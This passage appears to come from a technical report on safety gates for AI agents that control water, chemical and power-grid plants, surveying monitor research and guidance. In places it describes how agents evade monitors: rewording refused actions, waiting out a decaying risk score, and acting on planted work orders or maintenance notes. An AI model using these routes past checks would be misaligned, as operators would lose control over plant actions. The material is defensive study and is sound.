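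Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this assumption on judges that had to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. (Zero would mean no connection, and one would mean that they always failed together.) They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

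p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.56, this is 1.1 percent, or 28 times the figure for independent judges. The correlation comes from a different task, so these results for the waterworks are only an illustration:

| Judges | One violation gets through every | Permitted actions blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25 days | 10 |
| Two, with independent errors | 1,250 days | 19 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.56 | 44 days | 14 |
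| Two, with identical errors | 25 days | 10 |

Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges, and its majority vote was no better than its best single member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

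*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a far better result. Its panels of different models reviewed proposed changes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups. The models had specialist roles, including security auditor and backup reviewer, and some could veto a change.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
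| Panel that uses one model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies approved slightly more unsafe changes than a single model did. In a simulated stress test, the diverse panel's rate rose to 8.4 percent when errors were fully correlated.

Different models can't be the whole explanation for the 0.3 percent, given what Hossain and colleagues and Kohli found. When He and Yu replaced the specialist roles with generic ones, the panel approved 14.8 percent of unsafe changes. Each specialist also had its own selection of system data, which fits Ray's result that better information can improve the trade-off. He and Yu did not test the separate data on its own, so its share of the improvement is unknown. They wrote the scenarios from templates and included no industrial plants.

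For the waterworks, this suggests basing a second check on different evidence. A second model that reads the same mistaken report may well repeat its error, but a flow meter on the pipe doesn't depend on the report.

### What the model does after a block

These calculations assume that the model proposes the same 200 actions whether or not the gate blocks any. In practice, it may propose a different action after one is blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until an action is blocked. After that, one proposes nothing harmful, while the other may propose a new violation. Testing without the gate cannot reveal this difference.

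Ray then ran an agent on 949 tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate. A gate that used a judge with 3 billion parameters cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78 percent of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and five succeeded only with it. For a gate with a larger, more permissive judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocking changing what the agent did next.

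Retries could quickly spoil the waterworks figures. If the model rewords each refused violation until it has made ten attempts, and the judge has an independent 2 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent

With two violations a day, one would then get through about every three days instead of every 25. The judge would probably make similar decisions about similar wordings, so fewer violations would get through than this estimate suggests, but a model that learned from each refusal could get more through.

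The gate can count refusals exactly, even if it can't assess the wording. The site could send the matter to an operator after two refused calls for the same pump. The site should also test the model with the gate switched on, and record both how many violations the gate stops and what the model does after each refusal.

### When blocking is not a safe default

Ray's theory treats a blocked action as having no outside effect, so a record that was free of violations before the block stays that way. This describes a blocked email well, because not sending it leaves the world as it was. Ray notes that this part of the theory ignores delays, retries and other consequences of a block.

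A plant keeps changing while the gate blocks commands. Suppose the waterworks reservoir is draining, and the gate blocks a command to start a pump because the judge rates the report behind it as unreliable. The record of actions contains nothing wrong, but the town may run out of water. If the rule is that the reservoir must never run dry, the outflow of water can break it without any further command, and the gate can only observe this.

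Refusing a correction can also leave an old command in force. If a dosing pump is running at a steady rate and the water flow halves, the concentration of the chemical doubles. If a gate then blocks the model's request to slow the pump, the concentration stays at that higher level.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using monitors of this kind in safety-critical systems, since most of the rules there are safety properties. He is right about the rules, but the monitor enforces them by halting the program, so the site's operators have to work out what the plant will do when the program stops.

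*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), by contrast, covers software that must keep responding to its surroundings, so the check may edit an event but can't block, delay or suppress it. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which covers systems that combine software with physical processes, similarly requires the check to produce an output immediately for every event it receives. If the proposed output obeys the rule, the check passes it on unchanged.

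Unlike blocking, a fallback for a plant has to provide a suitable action at every moment, including when the model proposes nothing. Like any baseline controller, it also needs working equipment and has to take over in time. For each tool, the site should therefore ask what would happen if the gate blocked the call for an hour. If the consequences would be minor, as with a request for a report, blocking is enough.

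A fallback can also help enforce the supply rule. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) study monitors that can insert actions as well as stop a program, and so can enforce more rules than monitors that can only stop it. Suppose the waterworks must restore supply within four hours and its standby pump takes 90 minutes to refill the pipes. A timer can start that pump two hours into the outage, whatever the model is doing, which leaves half an hour to spare. The gate can also refuse any request to take the standby pump out of service during an outage. The pump may still fail to start, so the site also needs maintenance and spare equipment to meet the four-hour deadline.

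### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A pumping station has three pumps and needs two running. On Monday the model takes one out of service for maintenance, which the rules permit because the station can spare one. On Tuesday it begins a new task and takes out a second pump. If the automatic check keeps no record of earlier tasks, it approves both orders and leaves the station with only one working pump.

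Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Does Not Compose* that this is a general weakness of agents that run for long periods. Every single-task safeguard they know of clears its risk record when the task ends, while the agent's files and notes carry over. They prove that if a harmful series of tasks looks exactly like a harmless one to a monitor, the monitor must raise the alarm equally often for both. A more capable monitor doesn't help unless it also has evidence from outside the individual tasks, which for the pumps is their current status.

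One remedy is to carry a risk score from task to task and gradually lower it. Wu and colleagues show how an attacker can get around this by waiting. In their test, a suspicious event set the score to 0.8, each uneventful round multiplied it by 0.7, and the gate blocked risky actions when the score was 0.5 or above. No attack succeeded after one uneventful round, when the score was 0.56, but 97 percent succeeded after two, when it was 0.39. The waiting time stays the same however long the agent runs, so an attacker can repeat the attack.

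LoopHarness stops the score from fading once the agent or its input has broken certain fixed rules. No attacks then succeeded after any of the waiting times tested. But the system had no procedure for clearing the score, and in a test of how this affected its work, it never completed a full set of tasks. A site that locks the score this way needs a named person who can clear it after an investigation.

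LoopHarness also sets a hard budget of B suspect irreversible actions, after which the agent must stop. Suspect actions are those that fail a rule-based authorization check or come with evidence of an attack. If up to m actions can take effect between checks, the number of unauthorized actions that the rules can recognize is at most

B + m − 1

With a budget of three violations and two actions between checks, the limit is four violations, however long the agent runs. This holds even if the model that checks the agent's work is helping the agent, because the count doesn't rely on any model's judgment. Violations that look authorized need a separate bound, which depends on how often the checking model catches them.

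Across five kinds of attack, LoopHarness cut the success rate from 88–98 percent to 0.1 percent and still completed 97 percent of the harmless target tasks. The team aimed each kind of attack at a particular part of the system, so the results show that those parts work as designed, but they are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody planned for.

Approved actions with no sign of an attack don't count against the budget, since otherwise a long day of normal work would stop the agent. A plant needs a stricter limit, because ordinary approved actions can add up to serious harm. For example, ten small doses of a chemical can poison water even if each dose is safe alone. A cumulative limit should therefore include every dose and use physical units rather than the number of actions, since one wrong action might produce an unnecessary report while another empties a reservoir.

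A daily limit that resets at midnight allows 40 kg at 11:50 p.m. and another 40 kg at 12:10 a.m., so the site needs to limit the rolling 24-hour total or add an hourly limit. If two dosing pumps feed the same main, each could stay within its own cap while together they add too much, so the main needs a cap as well. The total should come from a flow meter, not from the model's reports. It must be preserved through restarts, and the model must not be able to change it.

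The waterworks also needs a plan for when it reaches the daily limit. If it has used its 40 kg by 6 p.m., the gate will block further doses and the town will get untreated water all evening. An alarm at 30 kg would help. At the normal rate of 1.5 kg an hour, an operator would have more than six hours to find out why the plant is using so much and decide what to do.

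## Limits on authority and evidence

An action can satisfy every physical limit and still be unacceptable if the model is not authorized to take it or based it on unreliable readings.

### A correct diagnosis and a bad action

Suppose a chemical reactor gives off heat as it consumes a liquid feed, and water flowing through an outer jacket carries the heat away. In this invented example, the reactor normally runs at 80°C, and the safety system trips it at 95°C. The temperature has reached 86°C and is rising by 0.6°C a minute. At that rate, the reactor will trip in 15 minutes.

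One model correctly concludes that cooling pump A is failing and proposes to start pump B. But pump B has an open maintenance permit, and a technician may have a hand inside it. Another model can't determine whether the pump is failing or a strainer is blocked. It proposes to cut the feed from 100 to 70 percent, which reduces the heat in either case, and to send someone to inspect the cooling circuit.

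A test that scored only the diagnosis would give the higher score to the model that could injure the technician. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the proposed action separately. Under its framework, a request to wait, check or ask for help can be appropriate even when the diagnosis is incomplete or wrong.

### One action through every tier

ADMITBench converts a model's reply into an action record. The record lists the action and its size, the diagnosis, the evidence and its sources, the checks already made, the model's authority and confidence, how to reverse the action, and details for an audit. Software compares the record with a plant profile, which is a set of files describing the equipment, hazards and procedures.

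The comparison has seven tiers. Here they are for the two reactor proposals, assuming that the model may propose actions for an operator to approve:

| Tier | What it checks | Cut the feed to 70 percent | Start pump B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and matches the profile | Pass: names a real valve and a size | Pass |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and fits the plant's state | Pass: two fresh thermometer readings agree | Pass |
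| T2 | The record shows enough understanding of the hazard | Pass: identifies overheating, cause unknown | Pass: identifies the cause too |
| T3 | Authority and procedure permit the action | Pass: the procedure allows cuts of up to 40 points | **Fail:** open permit on pump B |
| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable | Pass: the predicted peak is 91°C | Pass: the reactor cools at once |
| T5 | How useful the action is compared with other eligible ones | Loses some production | Not ranked |
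| T6 | A reviewer can reconstruct the verdict | Sources and checks on file | Failed check on file |

T0 to T4 are hard gates, and a record that fails any of them is ineligible. For an eligible record, the software combines scores between 0 and 1 from tiers T1 to T5:

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

Suppose the feed cut scores 0.9, 0.8, 1, 0.6 and 0.7, for a total of 0.775. If pump B scored 0 on T3 and 1 on everything else, the same formula would give it 0.80 and rank it first. ADMITBench avoids this by giving an ineligible record no total, so no benefit to the reactor can compensate for the danger to the technician.

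The hard gates use fixed rules and simulations rather than a language model as judge, so the same record always gets the same verdict under the same profile and software. That verdict can still be wrong, since pump B would pass if the profile's author forgot the rule about permits.

The August 2026 release contains two plant profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, but no results for any model. Both profiles come from the same project, so there is no evidence yet that outsiders could write one for a very different plant.

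In November, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) reported results for a related system in *OperAItor*, which used ADMITBench's checks as a live gate on a simulated acetone plant with 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With an agent built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, there were 13 stops when the only check was whether a command could be executed, 7 with ADMITBench's checks, and 15 when another language model judged the agent's actions instead.

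Agents built on three other models had 5 to 8 stops with some form of validation. This may be close to the best that single actions can achieve, since no action tested offline could have prevented a stop in four of the scenarios. But a stop here is usually a protective shutdown, which costs money and keeps people safe, so these results are better evidence that gates can preserve production than that they prevent accidents. Vyas and Mercangöz also warn that an overly strict gate can reject an action that would have helped.

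### Authority levels

The same proposal may be acceptable from one system and not from another. Misra and colleagues define three authority levels:

- **A0, advisory:** the model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest that someone else take over. It can't issue instructions to equipment.
- **A1, supervised:** the model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, once the procedure's preconditions hold.
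- **A2, constrained autonomous:** the model may choose from predefined actions inside an operating envelope, with the gates still in force.

A site can set different levels for different tools. The gas tank's model had A2 for small setpoint changes and A1 for starting equipment.

The model's authority may narrow during an incident, for example when a sensor fails or the plant leaves the model's ODD, but a claim in the model's output that the situation requires more authority must not widen it. That claim comes from the same reasoning the limits are meant to contain, which may rest on a false reading or on an instruction that an attacker planted. If a claim of urgency could widen the model's authority, anyone able to write a convincing maintenance note could widen it too.

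In some emergencies, wider authority would help. A person can grant it through a separate system that the model can't reach, for named equipment and a fixed time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies, recommends similar controls. It calls for a ban on agents changing their own privileges, and for expiry timers and a record of who granted what whenever an agent delegates authority. It also recommends automatically reducing an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

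Each step that narrows a model's authority gives operators more to do, probably when they are already busy. It can also interrupt a job halfway. For example, a model switching a town's water supply from one reservoir to another might lose authority after it has closed the old outlet but before it opens the new one. The site should make sure the fallback can finish or undo any sequence the model is allowed to start.

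### When the right answer is to wait

In ADMITBench, "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid actions where the plant profile calls for them. In one case in the distillation profile, the model lacks the authority to act directly and has to escalate.

A test that gives points only for corrective actions that work would reward guessing. Suppose 20 of its 100 incidents involve unreliable sensors. A model that guesses on those 20 will sometimes be right, while one that asks for a sensor check will score nothing on them. A site that picked the model with the higher score would install the one that guesses.

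The opposite failure is escalating everything. A model that did this would break few rules but be no help, so a site should also record how often the model hands over decisions it could have made.

A "verify" action should specify the reading to check and who will check it. An "escalate" action should specify the person to contact and the decision needed. A "hold" action needs a time limit because plant conditions keep changing during the hold.

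*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated formaldehyde plant. A pump draws methanol out of a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. When the automatic pressure control fails and the nitrogen stops, the pump keeps running and the pressure drops. If the operator does nothing, air can enter the tank, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

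Waiting has a deadline in the reactor as well. The temperature keeps climbing for a while after a feed cut, because some unreacted liquid remains. If it climbs by another 5°C, the cut has to start before the reactor reaches 90°C to avoid the trip at 95°C. The time available is

(95 − 5 − 86) / 0.6 = 6.7 minutes

If the operator takes ten minutes to approve the cut, the trip will still shut the reactor down. The site could have the conventional controller cut the feed automatically at 88°C, which would give a peak of 93°C. The operator would then have 3 minutes and 20 seconds to choose a better response, and the model's request would still be refused if the operator didn't reply.

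A "hold" should therefore go through the physical check at T4 like any other action. ADMITBench allows for this because the plant profile or the evaluator's settings fix how far ahead the simulation looks and which delays are unsafe. The model can't shorten the simulated period to leave out a late consequence.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate by default when they are uncertain. In a plant, this default is safe only if a fallback keeps the equipment running.

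### Limits on evidence

An evidence limit states what has to be true of the information behind an action. The simplest one is age. A reading goes out of date faster when the plant can change faster, so

maximum age = tolerable error / fastest plausible rate of change

If a decision can tolerate an error of 0.5°C and the reactor can heat by at most 3°C a minute, the reading must be under 10 seconds old. The timestamp has to show when the sensor took the measurement, not when a database copied it. A stuck sensor can keep sending the same value with new timestamps, so the gate should also check for readings that are suspiciously constant.

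Agreement between sensors is harder to judge. If one thermometer reads 86°C and another reads 91°C, their average of 88.5°C may be wrong for both. The model should ask for a check, and the protective logic should use the higher figure in the meantime. With three thermometers, using the middle reading protects against one wild value, but not against a technician's mistake in calibrating all three. A different kind of measurement is better evidence, because if the reactor is getting hotter and water is still flowing through the jacket, the water should come out warmer too. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output in this way, using vibration or voltage readings or their own senses.

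The source of the information matters most for a language model, because everything reaches it as text. A temperature and a sentence about a temperature can look alike. Misra and colleagues argue that trust should depend on where evidence came from, not on how the model describes it. They want the software to distinguish plant channels, retrieved documents, text that users typed, stale values and the model's own unsupported claims. A site could turn this into rules:

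| Source | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| Instrument, through a channel the model can't write to | Any action within the model's authority |
| Permit or maintenance register | Whether a precondition holds |
| Approved procedure, current revision | Which actions are permitted |
| Shift note, email or free text in a work order | A request to verify, hold or escalate |
| The model's own statement | Nothing, until another source confirms it |

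Under these rules, a note that reads "thermometer 2 is faulty, ignore it" can prompt a check of the thermometer but can't remove its readings from the calculation. The technician who wrote the note may well be right, and if so, updating the instrument's status in the register takes a minute. An attacker could still use notes to make the model hold, which is one more reason for a fallback that doesn't wait for the model.

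Software must label information with its source as it arrives, and the model must not be able to change the label. The agentic guidance recommends that agents consider how far to trust each data source, but small models did this badly in Ray's tests, so a gate should also apply the rules in the table.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes data out to the AI system, without giving that system a persistent connection back in. The model can then read the plant's data but not alter its instruments or records. If the site wants the model to do more than advise, its commands need a separate, restricted path into the plant's network.

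### What the security agencies ask of operators

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. Under the guidance, an operator that goes ahead should test the system away from the live plant and log the system's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. It should also set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control.

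The agencies want limits on AI that controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also worry that staff will lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The guidance is voluntary, although laws may impose duties on the same operators.

Stricter guidance on agentic AI followed on May 1, 2026, when CISA (2026) announced it with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under this guidance, organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access, especially to critical systems. They should give agents little autonomy at first and extend it in stages. People must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators must decide which actions count as high-impact. The agent should have no write access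 to its logs.

A literal reading of the low-risk rule would keep agents out of much of grid dispatch and chemical dosing. An operator could argue that a tight envelope makes a task low-risk, since moving a tank's setpoint by 0.1 bar can do little harm. This argument is reasonable where the site has calculated the worst outcome that the permitted actions could produce together, but it is much less convincing for a long plan whose effects depend on everything else happening in the plant.

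### Whether human approval works

Both sets of guidance rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

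People reject some bad advice. In an experiment with an aid that recommended maneuvering left or right, *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that participants complied 75 percent of the time when the aid was correct and 57 percent when it was wrong. Making the aid more transparent didn't help them reject its errors. They complied with wrong advice 61 percent of the time with the added transparency and 51 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

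Neither earlier experiment used a language model. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

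Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also did better immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, resolving 12 of 24 defects, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a visible failure seems to keep people alert only very briefly.

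Code reviewers who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. The reactor's operator had only 3 minutes and 20 seconds, though reviewing code is different from operating a reactor.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had little knowledge of the task or stake in it. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did something like their real job, so plant operators may do better than the programming participants. But the radiologists were experts too, and even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion.

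The experiment at the simulated formaldehyde plant is the closest to an industrial control room. Amazu and colleagues divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups with increasing levels of support, and analyzed the results of 87. The group with the most support had an AI system, not a language model, that detected faults early and listed recovery steps. In the two simpler faults, its members reacted and recovered faster than the group that had everything except the AI. In the third fault, which set off a flood of alarms, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. Their error rate was not significantly lower in any of the three faults.

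That experiment measured the benefit of advice but didn't test what operators do when the advice is wrong. Nobody appears to have published a control-room trial of wrong advice from a language model. There are reasons to expect a worse result than with older systems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible, and that people skip independent checks more often when they are mentally overloaded. Both effects would apply when operators consult a language model during a plant incident.

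### Making approval worth something

HSE assumes that operators miss one alarm response in ten, a far lower rate than that of reviewers who miss 43 defects out of 71. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a request for approval usually looks like every other request. A site should therefore use its automatic checks to flag problems in the request itself. For example, a request to start pump B could include a red line reading "open permit, technician signed in at 14:10", so that the operator sees the problem without having to suspect it first.

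The mistakes an approver can catch also depend on what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a single command. For example, an operator who approves "restore cooling" hasn't approved using pump B to do it. If the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the operator is only being notified and has no control over the action.

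Approval also takes time. If a proper check takes three minutes, 200 requests a day would take ten hours. The site could let the gates handle small, reversible actions and require the operator's approval only for the few that are hard to undo. For those, the screen should show instrument readings alongside the model's explanation, the predicted result, and the time left before the fallback acts.

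*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect errors, how long they take and whether the system recovers, instead of checking that an approval button exists. A site can do this in a simulator by mixing wrong requests with correct ones during a busy shift. Suppose operators wrongly approve the start of pump B in three cases out of ten. More training might reduce that to one in ten, which is still too often to keep the technician safe. A gate that reads the permit register would block the request whenever the register is correct.

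## An envelope for grid dispatch

Dispatch means deciding how much power each generator on a grid should produce. Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. The dispatcher looks for the cheapest combination of generators that meets demand without overloading any equipment.

Well-understood power flow physics helps grid engineers write an envelope, because a gate can calculate what most commands will do before releasing them. But the calculation depends on data about the grid, some of which may be wrong.

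### Ratings, frequency and the loss of one element

A line's rating is the most power it may carry. Current heats the conductor and makes it sag toward the ground, so a line can carry less on a hot, still day. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that a persistent overload may disconnect the line. Its power then shifts to other lines and may overload them too, so a local fault can become a blackout.

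Losing one power line can overload another, even if every line was within its rating beforehand. Suppose two identical lines run from a power station to a city, each rated at 100 MW and carrying 60 MW. If a tree brings one down, the other has to carry 120 MW. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. For this pair, N-1 limits the total flow to 100 MW, half their combined rating.

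Frequency shows whether generation matches demand. North American grids run at 60 Hz, and the frequency drops when generation falls short, because the spinning generators slow down. The speed of the drop depends on the grid's inertia constant H, which is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the grid's full capacity. If a fraction p of that capacity suddenly disappears, the frequency initially falls by

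60p / 2H hertz per second

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a simulated northeastern grid in which H is about 5.2 seconds. H drops to 3.1 seconds when wind turbines, which add almost no inertia, replace the largest generators. Losing 5 percent of capacity would make the frequency fall by 0.29 Hz a second in the first case and 0.48 in the second. That grid starts to cut off customers automatically at 59.4 Hz, which the frequency would reach in 2.1 seconds in the first case and 1.2 in the second if nothing responded.

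Generator governors respond first to a change in grid frequency. Automatic generation control (AGC) then adjusts the generators' setpoints every few seconds, and a conventional dispatch program typically recalculates the cheapest schedule every five minutes. A language model that takes several seconds to reply is too slow to do the work of the governors or AGC, but it could contribute to the five-minute dispatch.

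### What utilities use AI for in 2026

Forecasting is the most established use. Utility Dive lists load and weather forecasting among utilities' current uses of deep learning, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers forecasts and recommendations to operators. A bad forecast can lead to an expensive schedule or a shortage of reserves, but it can't directly change a generator's output.

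Grid operators mostly use language models for advice. The California grid operator, CAISO, uses AI agents to review requests to take equipment out of service. As reliability coordinator for much of the western US, it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, the agents check more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies, and human reviewers make the final decisions. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO.

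The figures measure speed but not how often the agents miss a problem. At a conference panel that included CAISO, someone asked about missed events, and the speakers recommended comparing AI with classical methods and keeping people in the loop. Khuhro also gives the example of an operator asking "Which outages impact COI?" The operator means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link, but a general-purpose chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance.

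Other tools help operators with alarms. One from EPRI (2026), the US electric industry's research institute, answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents another that runs on the control room's own computers. *Power system operational reliability evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that checks grid operations against written rules, and reports an average accuracy of 90 percent and a response time of 5.6 to 7 seconds. That may be good enough for an adviser, but a gate that misjudged one case in ten would be useless.

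Language models appear to take direct action only in research on simulated grids. Utilities have a practical reason for caution. According to one expert in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. In September 2026, New York's regulators warned of a "growing dependency" on AI. The US Department of Energy is nevertheless funding tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

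### A gate that calculates the power flow

An agent might receive a tampered work order to open (disconnect) a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command would be correctly formatted, and the agent might have permission to send it, but carrying it out could overload the neighboring lines. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for such cases.

The agent has no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose one of four typed commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off a fraction of the load at one point, or do nothing. The gate then works in four steps:

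1. It checks that the command names real equipment and that any number is within range.
2. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows.
3. It checks whether the predicted state belongs to the safe set S.
4. If the command passes both checks, the gate releases it. Otherwise the gate sends nothing, lists the limits that the command would break, and refers the matter to an operator or a separately certified controller.

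The second step is necessary because nobody can choose which line the power takes. It divides among all available routes according to how easily each one conducts. Rafy uses a standard simplification called DC power flow, which covers active power but ignores voltage limits:

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

Here p is the net power entering the grid at each junction, A records which junctions each line connects, and B records how easily each line conducts. The program solves the first equation for the voltage angles θ and uses them in the second to find the flow f on every line. If an agent proposed to open one of the city's two lines while each carried 60 MW, the calculation would show 120 MW on the other.

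A predicted state is in S if the grid is still in one piece, the calculation has a solution, every line is within its rating, every generator is between its minimum and maximum output, and load cuts are within their limits. Some of those limits protect critical customers. For a current state x and a command a, the release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

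where f̂ is the plant model's prediction, and 1 means release. Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid out of S, provided that every command goes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the prediction is exact.

This S doesn't include the N-1 criterion, so the gate would accept 60 MW on each of the two lines, although losing one would overload the other. Engineers could add the criterion by repeating the calculation for the loss of each element. The test network had 20 lines and five generators, so this would add 25 checks. At the median of 0.18 milliseconds per check, they would take about 5 milliseconds. A real grid has thousands of elements, but control rooms routinely run this kind of analysis.

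Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-junction network, using a random generator rather than a language model to propose commands. In each of 500 trials that represented attacks, the generator had an 84 percent chance of picking an unsafe command. It picked one in 421 of them.

| Check before release | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Correct format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 210 |
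| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check caught none of the unsafe commands because they were all well formed. TwinGridShield also released every safe command. But the test and the gate used the same plant model, as in the F-16 simulation. Rafy points out that the perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its rule, not that the rule keeps a real grid safe. Because the commands were randomly generated, the test also can't show how often a language model would propose something unsafe, or what it would try after a refusal.

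The gate keeps a log of the grid's state, each proposed command, and the reason for each decision. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that tampering with an old entry is detectable. The log would help a utility reconstruct what an agent did, but the utility would have to record separately what the agent had read.

### When the ratings are wrong

In a second experiment, Rafy changed the simulated grid but not the gate's data, so the two no longer matched. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

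| Size of the error | Load at each junction wrong by up to this much | True line ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors do less damage than rating errors because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. The rating errors in this test were all in the dangerous direction.

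Suppose the plant model lists a line's rating as 100 MW, but the line can really carry only 80 MW. A command that would put 90 MW on it passes the check and overloads the line by 10 MW. If engineers lower the gate's limit to 80 MW, the gate blocks the command. In general, if the true rating could be below the listed one by a fraction δ, the gate should use

limit = (1 − δ) × listed rating

This margin costs money whenever the listed rating is right. A line that could carry 100 MW now carries at most 80 MW, and more expensive generators have to supply the other 20 MW. If their power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, the margin on this one line costs 20 × 30 × 24 = $14,400 a day. Inspecting the line and measuring the weather along it may well be cheaper, since a more accurate rating needs a smaller margin.

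A margin also covers only the error that engineers calculated it for. Shamseldein compared a fast approximation of line flows with a full calculation for 200 random dispatches and recommended a margin of 10.24 MW. The lines in that grid have emergency ratings of 600 to 1,400 MW, so the margin takes up less than 2 percent of each line's capacity. But if the listed rating of a 600 MW line were 20 percent too high, the error would be 120 MW, almost twelve times the margin.

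### When the grid is already outside its limits

After a storm, several lines may be overloaded at once. Suppose line C is 20 MW over its limit and line D is 10 MW over, and each needs a different generator to reduce its output. A gate that requires a safe result will reject either reduction on its own because the other line would still be overloaded. Doing nothing also fails TwinGridShield's check, yet that is what happens after a rejection.

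*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is dangerous to allow any action that reduces the total overload, because the total can fall while one line's overload grows. If two lines are each 10 MW over their limits, an action that leaves one 19 MW over and the other 0.1 MW over reduces the total from 20 to 19.1 MW. But it nearly doubles the overload on one line, which may then disconnect.

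They also prove that no other single score solves the problem. For example, line C might be 20 MW over its limit in one state, while C and D are each 9 MW over in another. Any score must rank one of these states as no worse than the other, so a gate that relies on the score will allow a move in at least one direction. Moving from the first state to the second overloads D, and moving from the second to the first pushes C from 9 to 20 MW over.

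SiLR keeps the lines separate. It simulates the proposed action and admits it only if

- no line or other element becomes newly overloaded, and
- no existing overload grows by more than 5 percent, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.

With C and D, SiLR would allow either generator to go first. It labels an action "pass" if the action clears every violation, and "safe progress" if some violations remain but the action meets both conditions. Any other action fails, and the agent can propose another.

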